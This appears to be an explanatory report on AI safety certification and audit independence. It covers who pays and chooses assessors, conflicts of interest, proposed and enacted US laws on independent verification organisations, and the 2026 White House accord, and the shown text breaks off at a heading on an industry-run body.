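# Industry funding and the independence of AI safety certification

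## How AI safety certification works and why the payer matters

In AI safety certification, an outside organisation checks an AI system, or the company that builds it, against a written standard and formally declares that it complies. Accountants, aircraft inspectors and product-testing laboratories have long done similar work. The practice is newer in AI, where the first international standard for how a company should govern its AI work dates from 2023.

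Customers, insurers and governments want outside checks because they can rarely judge an AI company's safety claims themselves. Much of the evidence is confidential, and interpreting it takes specialist skill. But the company usually chooses the examiner, pays for the work or controls what the examiner may see, which gives it some power over the result. Supporters of outside checks disagree about how much that power matters and who else could pay.

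In this report, a *developer* is a company that builds the AI model or system being examined. An *assessor* is any outside organisation that tests, evaluates or audits a developer's systems or practices.

### Four roles in one certificate

In January 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had obtained a certificate for its "AI management system", the policies, testing routines and lines of responsibility it uses to manage its AI work (Anthropic, 2025). The certification involved four roles.

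The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the standard ISO/IEC 42001. ISO publishes standards but does not issue certificates, so a company that advertises itself as "ISO certified" was certified by another organisation.

Schellman Compliance, a private firm, checked Anthropic against the standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, breaks this kind of work into steps. The assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspecting or auditing. Someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the client meets the requirements, and if it does, the assessor issues a formal statement. Later checks, known as surveillance, keep the statement valid.

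The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a North American body, had accredited Schellman. Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that an assessor is competent and impartial. Other countries have their own accreditors, and an assessor can hold accreditation from several. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March 2026 that it was the first to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the American, British and Dutch bodies together. Accreditors work from written standards. ISO (2025) published the one for AI, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, six months after Anthropic's announcement. Until then, the only international rules accreditors had were the general ones for certifiers of management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

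Under this kind of scheme, the client, here Anthropic, pays for certification. According to a clause in the general rules for certifiers, as summarised by ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditor, paying clients are also a potential threat to the certifier's impartiality. ACCREDIA told its inspectors that a certifier may not sell advice on management systems or own shares in a company it certifies, apart from trivial holdings bought on the stock market. Having only a handful of clients, or a single one, is acceptable so long as the certifier manages the threat in its own risk analysis, though the accreditor may watch more closely. The biggest financial tie in the arrangement is thus subject to one of the softest rules. A certifier needs income, and a ban on client fees would abolish the model. But accreditation, as it works today, restricts the secondary conflicts of interest and leaves the main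 one, the client's payment, in place.

A certificate addresses only what its standard covers, no matter who pays for it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot with a dangerous heating element, which can still pass if the standard covers only the electrical safety of the cord. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI work, so a certificate against it does not establish that a particular Claude model is safe.

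### Evaluation, audit, certification and guideline

In *Assessing AI*, a study for the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Bogen (2025) found that people often use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and similar words interchangeably, and then misunderstand each other about what a check can deliver. The differences matter when considering who pays, because each activity gives a developer something different to influence.

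An *evaluation* is a test that measures what an AI model or system does. For example, an assessor might ask Claude several hundred questions about dangerous chemistry and record how often it gives usable help. Carnahan and Phelps say explicitly that testing by itself includes no formal statement that anything meets a requirement. Someone may later base such a statement on the evidence that testing provides.

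An *audit* is a check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. Here the assessor would ask whether Anthropic ran the chemistry tests its own policy promised, whether the results reached the people who decided on release, and whether the safeguards described on paper exist in the product. Such work needs documents and interviews as well as a model to query. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set the bar high: their proposed audits of the most advanced developers would rest on deep, secure access to non-public information, whereas most outside assessment today relies on public information and public products. (They also use "evaluation" more widely than the sense given above, to take in measurements of organisations as well as of models.)

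*Certification* adds a formal statement that a system or organisation meets a particular standard. A *standard* is a written set of requirements precise enough for someone to check whether they have been met. Buyers can rely on a certification without reading the long file of evidence behind it, which makes it useful but also makes a wrong one harmful.

A *guideline* is written advice on good practice, and by itself it includes no check that anyone follows it. One recent example is the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), which a network of government AI institutes drew up for people who test language models. Certifiers have taken the difference between a guideline and a standard seriously. When ISO published ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility, in 2010, the international association of accreditors resolved that there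 would be no accredited certification to it. ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) reported that the document was never meant for certification and that any certificate would be a misuse of it. Because a guideline alone involves no assessor, a developer has no one to pressure, but the public also gets no finding on whether the developer followed it.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

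An assessor is independent *in fact* if it is free from pressure over its findings. It is independent *in appearance* if it has no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt that freedom. Accreditors recognise both. ACCREDIA lists "real and perceived impartiality" among the risks a certifier must manage. FINAS (2022), the Finnish accreditor, holds that a body's belief in its own impartiality is not enough, because its activities must also appear impartial to outsiders.

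Financial ties and biased judgement do not always occur together. An assessor with a large contract from a developer may report exactly what it finds, while one with no contract may soften its report because the lead tester hopes for a job at the developer. Outsiders cannot observe the pressure on a person's judgement, so rule-makers regulate ties, which they can observe. This is a reasonable second best. For the same reason, an assessor's assurance that money has never swayed it is weak evidence of its independence, even when the assurance is sincere.

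Outsiders should also look at who controls an assessment, because a developer could have full control without paying the assessor. Bogen sorts assessments into low, medium and high independence by who decides which systems are examined, what questions the assessor may ask and whether the findings are published. A self-assessment ranks low. Verification by a credible outsider with no strong interest in the result ranks in the middle. An inquiry ranks high only if there are no constraints on its scope or on how the assessor describes the findings.

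### How an assessor can depend on a developer

Fees are the obvious tie between an assessor and the developer it assesses. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. They doubt that AI assessors could meet such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers, and suggest that the threshold may have to be higher.

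A developer's power to choose and rehire its assessor can influence certification even when the fee is the same whether the developer passes or fails. Brundage and colleagues consider such a fee necessary but not sufficient, because the assessor may still suspect that next year's contract depends on this year's findings. Even when assessors all judge honestly, they may differ in strictness, and if developers prefer the lenient ones, those assessors will get the work.

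**Consulting sales** give an assessor two reasons to be lenient. An assessor that helped design a safety process will be reluctant to fail it, and one that hopes to sell advice has more at stake than the audit fee. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditor, reproduces the text of ISO/IEC 42006, which bars certifiers from selling their certification clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Certifiers also may not run a client's internal audits, even if they call them "inspections". Where a related firm gave the advice, the recognised remedy under the general rules is to wait at least two years before certification.

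**Equity** is a hard conflict of interest to avoid in AI because many of the people who understand frontier systems once worked for a developer and still own part of it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They don't propose a total ban, which might leave too few qualified people. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell at short notice, so a rule requiring auditors to divest first would be difficult to follow.

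**Donations** matter because many AI assessors are non-profits. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations that assess AI are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. A gift from a developer, or from a donor whose wealth is in a developer's shares, can make an assessor as reluctant to offend that developer as a contract would, and a rule that limits fees won't cover it.

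**Staff movement** can affect the independence of individual auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred full-time employees worldwide specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier AI. In so small a field, an auditor is quite likely to know the people being audited, to have worked with them, or to want to work with them. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period between jobs. Where that would exclude too many skilled people, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task and never as lead auditor.

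An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer still depends on it for **access**. Suppose a charity that takes no developer's money, holds no shares and sells no advice wants to test an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities. Only the developer can supply the model, along with the internal test results and documents that would show whether the charity's own tests were any good. No general rule obliges the developer to cooperate, so the charity must negotiate testing time, tools and rights to review the draft report. It must ask again when a new model arrives a few months later. Its staff joined to study the newest systems and its donors expect reports on them, so the charity could lose its reason to exist if an embarrassing finding led the developer to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure as implicit, and they point out that older auditing fields reduce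 it with mandatory audits and standard terms, which AI mostly lacks.

Developers may refuse to give assessors information for reasons other than punishment. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that assessors often struggle to obtain the information they need because of commercial secrecy, the rush to ship a product, or poor record-keeping. The cause makes little difference to assessors, since they cannot easily tell whether a refusal is punitive.

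A government laboratory can have the same dependence if it tests by invitation. For this reason, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compared auditing regimes in nine high-risk industries, recommends that regulators guarantee access. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a developer refuses access without an adequate reason, the assessor should draw an adverse inference and state it in the report, as financial auditors do. Assessors could do this without new law.

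### The renewal problem in numbers

A small example shows how these ties can turn into an incentive. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose an assessor earns $1m a year from one developer, and in this year's audit it finds a fault serious enough to justify a failing report. The developer has a 90% chance of renewing the contract if the assessor passes it anyway, and a 50% chance if the assessor fails it. An honest report would therefore cost the assessor an expected $400,000 (40% of $1m).

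A false pass can also cost the assessor money. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone discovers it and the assessor then pays a $5m penalty. The expected loss is $250,000, which is $150,000 less than the cost of failing the developer.

More generally, a false pass pays whenever

(drop in chance of renewal × annual fee) > (chance of detection × penalty).

A reformer can work on either side of that inequality.

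| Situation | Expected cost of an honest fail | Expected cost of a false pass | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $400,000 | $250,000 | Pass |
| Detection doubles to 10% | $400,000 | $500,000 | Fail |
| Renewal no longer depends on the result | $0 | $250,000 | Fail |

With the other figures fixed, the incentive reverses once the chance of detection exceeds 8% or the penalty exceeds $8m. The two remedies in the table require different institutions. Raising detection requires someone to re-check assessors' work who is good enough to catch their errors. Renewal can be separated from the result only if someone other than the developer decides who gets the next contract. Developers could still supply the money under either remedy.

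The example also applies to a charity that takes no fees. If the fee is zero and the $1m represents the value to the charity of another year of access, the calculation gives the same result.

This model is crude, and some of what it omits makes the problem worse. It counts only one year. If a developer that has renewed once has a 90% chance of renewing each year after that, the assessor can expect $9m in future fees after a pass and $5m after a fail (ignoring interest). Honesty then costs the assessor $4m, and a $5m penalty would deter a single false pass only if the chance of detection were above 80%. Insurance may also weaken the penalty. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to carry cover for certain liabilities or have an equivalent arrangement, and the assessor does not bear any part of the $5m that an insurer pays.

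The calculation also omits professional norms and long-term reputation, both of which favour honesty. Many auditors would fail the developer and accept the loss because they regard that as their job. If exposure would also drive away $5m of business from other clients, the expected cost of a false pass doubles to $500,000, and honesty is again cheaper. How much reputation helps depends on why those clients want certification. A developer that wants to convince sceptical customers needs an assessor known to be strict, while one that only needs a certificate for a tender may not care.

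The model also makes the decision look more deliberate than it usually would be. Real findings involve many judgement calls, such as whether a fault is serious or merely notable, and Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards the client can be unconscious. The incentive can therefore have an effect without anyone doing the arithmetic. Showing that it does have one requires evidence, such as experiments on auditor pay in other industries.

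### Four answers

Proposals multiplied in 2026. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September survey of them, warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. There are four main positions on who pays and who chooses.

Some people would let developers keep hiring and paying their assessors, with government licensing to keep the assessors honest. Others would give the work to industry-run standards and testing bodies because they think the industry has the expertise. A third group would have the industry pay for assessments but not choose the assessors, for instance through the common fund proposed in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Others would use public money for expert guidelines and for government testing of the most dangerous capabilities.

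## The case for assessors hired and paid by developers

People who want developers to keep hiring their own assessors argue first that government has too little expertise. Methods for testing advanced models change within months, and most of the people who understand them work at developers or at a few specialist organisations. An agency that wrote detailed technical rules would have to recruit those people on government pay, and its rules might be obsolete by the time they took effect. Self-regulation avoids the delay, but it lets each company decide how much risk the public should bear. Supporters of a licensed private market hope to avoid both problems by having officials decide what counts as safe enough and private assessors work out how to check it.

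### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private firms. Officials would set the required outcomes, and the private regulators would choose the methods. These regulators would compete for clients and could lose their licences if those clients fell short.

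For example, a legislature could set a maximum rate of serious crashes for self-driving cars. One private regulator might require thousands of hours of simulation before each software update, while another might monitor cars on the road and restrict them when near-misses increased. The legislature would not need to know in advance which method was better, because it could compare the crash records. Manufacturers would prefer the regulator that met the target at the lowest cost, so competition would give regulators a commercial reason to improve their methods, which a single agency lacks.

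On this view, company funding is an advantage. The cost of oversight falls on the firms that create the risk, and the budget grows with the industry without a yearly vote in the legislature. Assessors with commercial income can offer salaries closer to those at the developers. Competition also gives some protection against capture, in which an oversight body comes to serve those it oversees. If one assessor becomes too lenient, the government can remove it and the others carry on, whereas a captured agency is much harder to replace. But because companies choose their regulators, Hadfield and Clark say the model needs a government that is able and willing to check the regulators and remove bad ones.

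Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that chose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection gives developers a reason to seek certification even though no law requires it. It may also steer them away from disreputable certifiers, since a certificate is worth less if the government might soon withdraw the certifier's authorisation.

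Fathom, a US non-profit, promotes a similar design based on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private assessors that a government has licensed or designated. It argues for the current federal bill on the grounds that the government would set one public standard, license competing verifiers, let them refine their methods, and revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also favours this flexibility, arguing that a law that licenses verifiers can last longer than one that contains detailed technical standards.

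Assessors' results are harder to measure in AI than in cars. Car crashes happen often enough for a regulator to compare one firm's clients with another's. The disasters that worry AI policymakers are rare, and a lenient assessor and a strict one could both go years without seeing one. A government would therefore have to judge AI assessors largely by their methods, which requires much of the expertise that this arrangement was supposed to make unnecessary. This is a serious problem for the theory but doesn't refute it, because checking a few assessors' methods is still a smaller job than checking every developer's models, and an agency can compare two assessors' reports on the same developer without doing either assessment itself.

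### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed American proposal of this kind is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. It is not yet law, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), records its referral to two House committees.

The bill would create two checks with different rules on independence. A "large" developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its published safety framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. A "very large" developer would also need an IVO to assess whether that framework is good enough. The difference matters because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

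| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need it | Revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI spending over 36 months | Revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending over 36 months |
| Question | Does the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and the practices around it adequate? |
| Who selects the assessor | The developer | The developer, from the licensed IVOs |
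| Who pays | The developer may pay | The bill does not specify |
| Financial interests | None allowed in either direction | Left to later regulations |
| Pay that depends on the result | Not allowed | Left to later regulations |
| Minimum frequency | Yearly | Every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The government and the developer together |

The bill's clearest conflict-of-interest rules cover the compliance audit. A developer could not retain an auditor if either had "a financial interest in the other". It could pay for the work, but neither the payment nor its size could depend on the findings. The bill does not define a financial interest. Since it allows fees, the term presumably covers things like shares and loans, but there is no exception for trivial holdings, as there is in accreditors' rules. It is also unclear whether the ban covers the holdings of individual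 staff. If an employee of the auditor still owns stock from an old job at the developer, that might count as a financial interest of the firm, or it might only be a conflict to disclose in the report, which must list any conflicts among the people who worked on it.

The bill contains fewer fixed rules for IVOs, which would do the more demanding work. It gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to write regulations on conflicts of interest. The regulations must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. Before issuing a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry".

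That finding could be very strict or nearly meaningless. Independence from a whole industry is a higher bar than independence from one client, yet an IVO assesses AI companies and will depend on their fees unless someone else pays. If the Under Secretary decides that an applicant expecting all its income from three developers lacks independence from the industry, few specialist firms could ever qualify. If such an applicant can still get a license, the finding will restrict shareholdings and board seats but not fee income, the largest tie, much as accreditation does today.

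The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of six grounds:

- the IVO's plan for how it will carry out assessments is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from that plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
- models that it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
- changes in technology make its methods obsolete;
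- it fails to comply with its duties under the bill.

Under an exception to the fourth ground, an IVO keeps its licence if it had already identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An assessor that wants to protect itself therefore has a reason to write problems down, even if doing so displeases the client. But it may also protect itself by writing long lists of routine recommendations, in which the important one is easy to miss.

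Several other provisions address the dependence on access described in the previous section. A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limits on what it could see. A developer that refused access could face a civil penalty of up to $1m for each day of the violation. The IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. Its report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unwelcome final version. These provisions improve on today's arrangements, in which an assessor usually has to negotiate for all of this.

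But the developer would still choose its IVO. The bill requires the developer to "retain" a licensed IVO but doesn't specify how long the engagement lasts, whether the developer must periodically change IVOs, or whether it may dismiss one after a bad report. The natural reading is that the developer pays the IVO it retains, and nothing in the IVO provisions creates a public budget or common fund to pay IVOs. The Under Secretary could add rules on selection and dismissal by regulation. Without them, an honest IVO could still lose its next contract because of its findings.

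The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and the wording is broad enough to let a second IVO carry it out. That would make a false pass more likely to be detected, as long as the Under Secretary uses the power often enough for assessors to expect it.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors without any law requiring it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

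The accord describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside assessor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. For the third layer, the accord says each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). "Partner with" is an odd phrase for an audit because it lets the company choose its assessor and doesn't specify how separate the two should be.

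Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could thus keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic's management system, and Schellman sells the accredited services that stricter rules would favour. However, the accord's wording supports her criticism. In her example, a firm that helped design a developer's controls could agree to a narrow scope, test those controls and issue a favourable report, and nothing in the accord would address this.

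The signatories added dates to their pledges at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to the White House statement reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post), each company agreed to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

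The order of those deadlines is itself a problem, because each company is due to hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due. The company will write the standards, choose the auditor who checks them and, unless it arranges otherwise, pay for the audit. A good auditor might use that month to push for better standards, but it would then be auditing rules it helped to write.

The accord still has some value. It publicly commits the heads of six major companies to the principle that an outsider should check their controls. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they acknowledged that legislation may eventually make sense. For now, the accord is the weakest form of developer-paid assessment, because it doesn't require assessors to hold a licence that they could lose for bad work.

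### State laws

California now has a system for recognising assessors but does not require anyone to use it. The official text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page shows that Governor Gavin Newsom approved the main bill, SB 813, on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, although accounts have differed on whether it passed. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs.

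The law allows an IVO to accept payment from the party it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that tie payment to the result. When the agency sets its criteria, it must consider whether an IVO is free of operational or management dependence on the client, and whether the client has control over its conclusions. Once designated, an IVO must report each year on changes in funding that bear on its independence. In its procedures for suspending or ending a designation, the agency must consider, among other things, conflicts of interest that impair independence. The law also states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California.

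SB 813 began much closer to Ball's proposal. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) would have given developers civil immunity for harms from an AI model that a designated private body had certified. Fathom was the bill's source, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), an analysis of a later draft. The immunity was dropped before the bill became law. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Dropping the immunity fixed the most worrying feature of the original, that a lenient certifier could have sold legal protection, but it also took away much of a developer's reason to volunteer.

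Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the agency must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. According to a summary by CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks Californian legislation, the bill bans auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and from taking on work where a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both.

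Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter, *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026) contrasts it with the rules in California and New York, which require developers to disclose safety information but not to have anyone verify it. A mandate creates the demand for audits that California's voluntary scheme may lack. But it also brings in developers who would not have bought an audit voluntarily, and they have the least reason to look for a demanding auditor.

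Connecticut chose a small trial of private verification. Substitute Senate Bill 5 became Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026), which was enacted on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). An official analysis of an earlier version (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) describes a pilot programme in which the state's consumer protection department could approve up to five outside bodies to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A policy institute would then evaluate the results. A pilot this small cannot provide much evidence about catastrophic risk, but it could show whether private verifiers find what state officials would have found, a question on which there is little direct evidence in AI.

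### Limits on what one client may pay

A ban on result-based pay still allows an assessor to get most of its income from one client. Assessors and researchers have been working on stricter rules of their own. In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems from outside, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, closely examines the finances of the audit firm and its staff. It discusses rules in other professions that limit one client's share of a firm's annual fees to 10% or 15%.

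Such a limit works by keeping an assessor from depending too heavily on any one client. A firm that gets a tenth of its income from a developer can deny it certification and survive losing its business. If the share is half, the firm may have to lay people off, and its staff will know that while they write the report.

Limits on the share of income an assessor can receive from one client would be hard to meet in AI. If its clients pay equal fees, a firm needs at least ten to stay within a 10% limit and at least seven to stay within 15%. The White House accord has six signatories. If a single assessor audited all six for equal fees and did no other work, each would supply about 17% of its income, above both limits. If two assessors split the six evenly, each client would supply a third of its assessor's income.

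The regulatory-market model needs several competing assessors, so that the government can compare them and replace the bad ones. It also needs each assessor to have many clients, so that no client matters too much. It is hard to have both with so few developers at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act could make the shortage of clients worse, since it lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. A strict limit on the share of fees an assessor can get from one client would also keep out new firms, because an assessor that has just signed its first client gets all its fees from one company.

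An assessor depends less on any one developer if it has plenty of other business. A $1m audit is only 1% of the income of a firm that earns $100m from certifying cloud providers and payment companies. A limit on the share of revenue from one client therefore favours large general assurance firms over specialist AI evaluators, although the specialists may be better at finding dangerous capabilities. The firm-wide percentage can also understate dependence. The partner who runs the AI practice may depend on one developer for most of that practice's revenue, and for a promotion, even if losing the developer would barely affect the firm as a whole.

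If AI does need a higher threshold, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, it would be sensible to start with a high one and lower it as the market grows, provided that the rule also requires public disclosure of each client's share from the beginning. Without that disclosure, a temporary exemption could easily become permanent without outsiders knowing.

### Shopping for a lenient assessor

The main objection to this model is that developers will look for the assessor most likely to pass them. Critics have long made the same complaint about credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

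Shopping for a favourable assessor can raise a developer's chance of a mistaken pass even if every assessor is honest, because honest experts sometimes disagree. Suppose that three assessors each have a 20% chance of missing a serious fault in a system, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer that picks one at random has a 20% chance of a mistaken pass. If it can sound out all three first and hire whichever looks most favourable, that rises to 49%, the chance that at least one of them misses the fault.

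Developers will tend to describe a strict assessor as slow, expensive or hard to work with, and some of those complaints will be true. If enough developers switch to other assessors, the strict firm will eventually have to relax its standards or close.

Defenders of the model reply that licences, liability and reputation restrain developers from shopping for lenient assessors. The licence is the strongest of the three restraints. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to approve an IVO's methods before it took on any clients, which would limit how lenient a legal assessor could be. Developers could still shop, but only among assessors whose methods had been approved. It would also be harder to shop on the basis of actual findings, because the Under Secretary would already have a bad report by the time the developer saw it.

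The threat of losing its licence deters an assessor more when it has more income to lose. In the renewal example from the previous section, which uses invented figures, an assessor could expect $9m in future fees from a developer if it passed a faulty system and $5m if it failed the system. Suppose that the government revokes the licence of any assessor it catches in a false pass, and that the assessor then loses all its future income. If the developer is its only client, the assessor risks $9m to gain $4m, so it does better by being honest only if the chance of being caught is above 44%. With five such clients, it risks $45m for the same $4m, and the threshold falls to about 9%. With ten clients, the threshold is about 4%.

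Revocation and revenue limits therefore support each other, but both work best for assessors with many clients, and the frontier market has few. Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence. If only three IVOs hold licences and one covers two very large developers, revoking its licence would leave both developers in need of a replacement that may have no spare staff. The assessor can guess that the government would rather issue a warning. The FRONTIER Act does require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the number and capacity of IVOs and on threats to their independence. Congress would then know about a shortage, though reporting alone would not increase the number of assessors.

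**Liability** is a much weaker restraint under the FRONTIER Act than the general argument suggests, because the bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and only if they could prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. They could not sue over property damage, so if an IVO knowingly passed a dangerous model that then carried out a cyberattack that cost companies $2bn but hurt nobody, the companies could not recover the money from the IVO. Unlike developers, IVOs would also face no civil penalties under the bill, although they could lose their licences for a knowing misrepresentation.

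There is a reasonable argument for some protection from liability. An assessor with fifty employees could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and that risk might leave it unable to buy insurance or unwilling to take the work. But a bill could cap damages at a multiple of the assessor's fees, or protect honest mistakes while still allowing suits for gross negligence. Near-total immunity goes well beyond what is needed to get a market started, and it leaves the licence as almost the only check on assessors. Other reformers would instead require insurance, or stop developers from choosing their own assessors.

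**Reputation** helps keep assessors honest when the people who rely on their reports can tell a good assessor from a bad one and care about the difference. Californian courts may become one such audience. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case, so a developer that expects to be sued has a reason to hire an assessor who will stand up to cross-examination. Large customers and insurers could have a similar effect, and the redacted reports that the FRONTIER Act requires to be published would help them judge assessors.

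However, an assessor also has a reputation among the developers who might hire it. The market has half a dozen major buyers whose staff know one another, so they will hear that a firm is difficult at least as quickly as they hear that it is thorough. The public will usually learn which assessors were too lenient only after something has gone wrong. Reputation is the main restraint on the auditors that the accord's signatories are due to hire by 31 December, and the accord doesn't commit anyone to publishing what those auditors find.

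## The case for standards and testing bodies run by industry

A developer cannot shop for a lenient assessor if every developer has to use the same one. Some of the largest AI companies want to set up a shared body that would write safety standards for all of them, and perhaps test their models too. The industry would pay for it jointly, so no single company could hire or fire it. But the companies together could strongly influence what counts as passing.

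Supporters' first argument is expertise, which defenders of private assessors also cite. Developers employ many of the specialists and own the computers needed to test advanced models at scale. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, want to limit the companies' influence but agree that this expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. That is a good reason to have company engineers help build the tests, but a weaker reason to let companies decide what result is good enough, because that depends on how much risk the public should bear, and engineers have no special knowledge of that.

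An industry body can also start work without waiting for a law. Washington's improvised measures have been hard on developers. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Some governments are content to let industry lead. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards and says it does not want to impose requirements. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the promises that six companies made at the White House in September as a path towards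 self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open.

Political control is another concern. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. This concern is fair, but it supports a body independent of the government, not necessarily one run by developers.

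One argument is that companies want to prevent each other's accidents. If one company's model helped someone release a pathogen, customers and legislators might not distinguish between that company and its rivals. But a company that spends an extra month on testing may lose business to one that doesn't. A common rule would let them all slow down together. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued in Europe that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could avoid a competitive "race to the bottom".

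### A FINRA for AI

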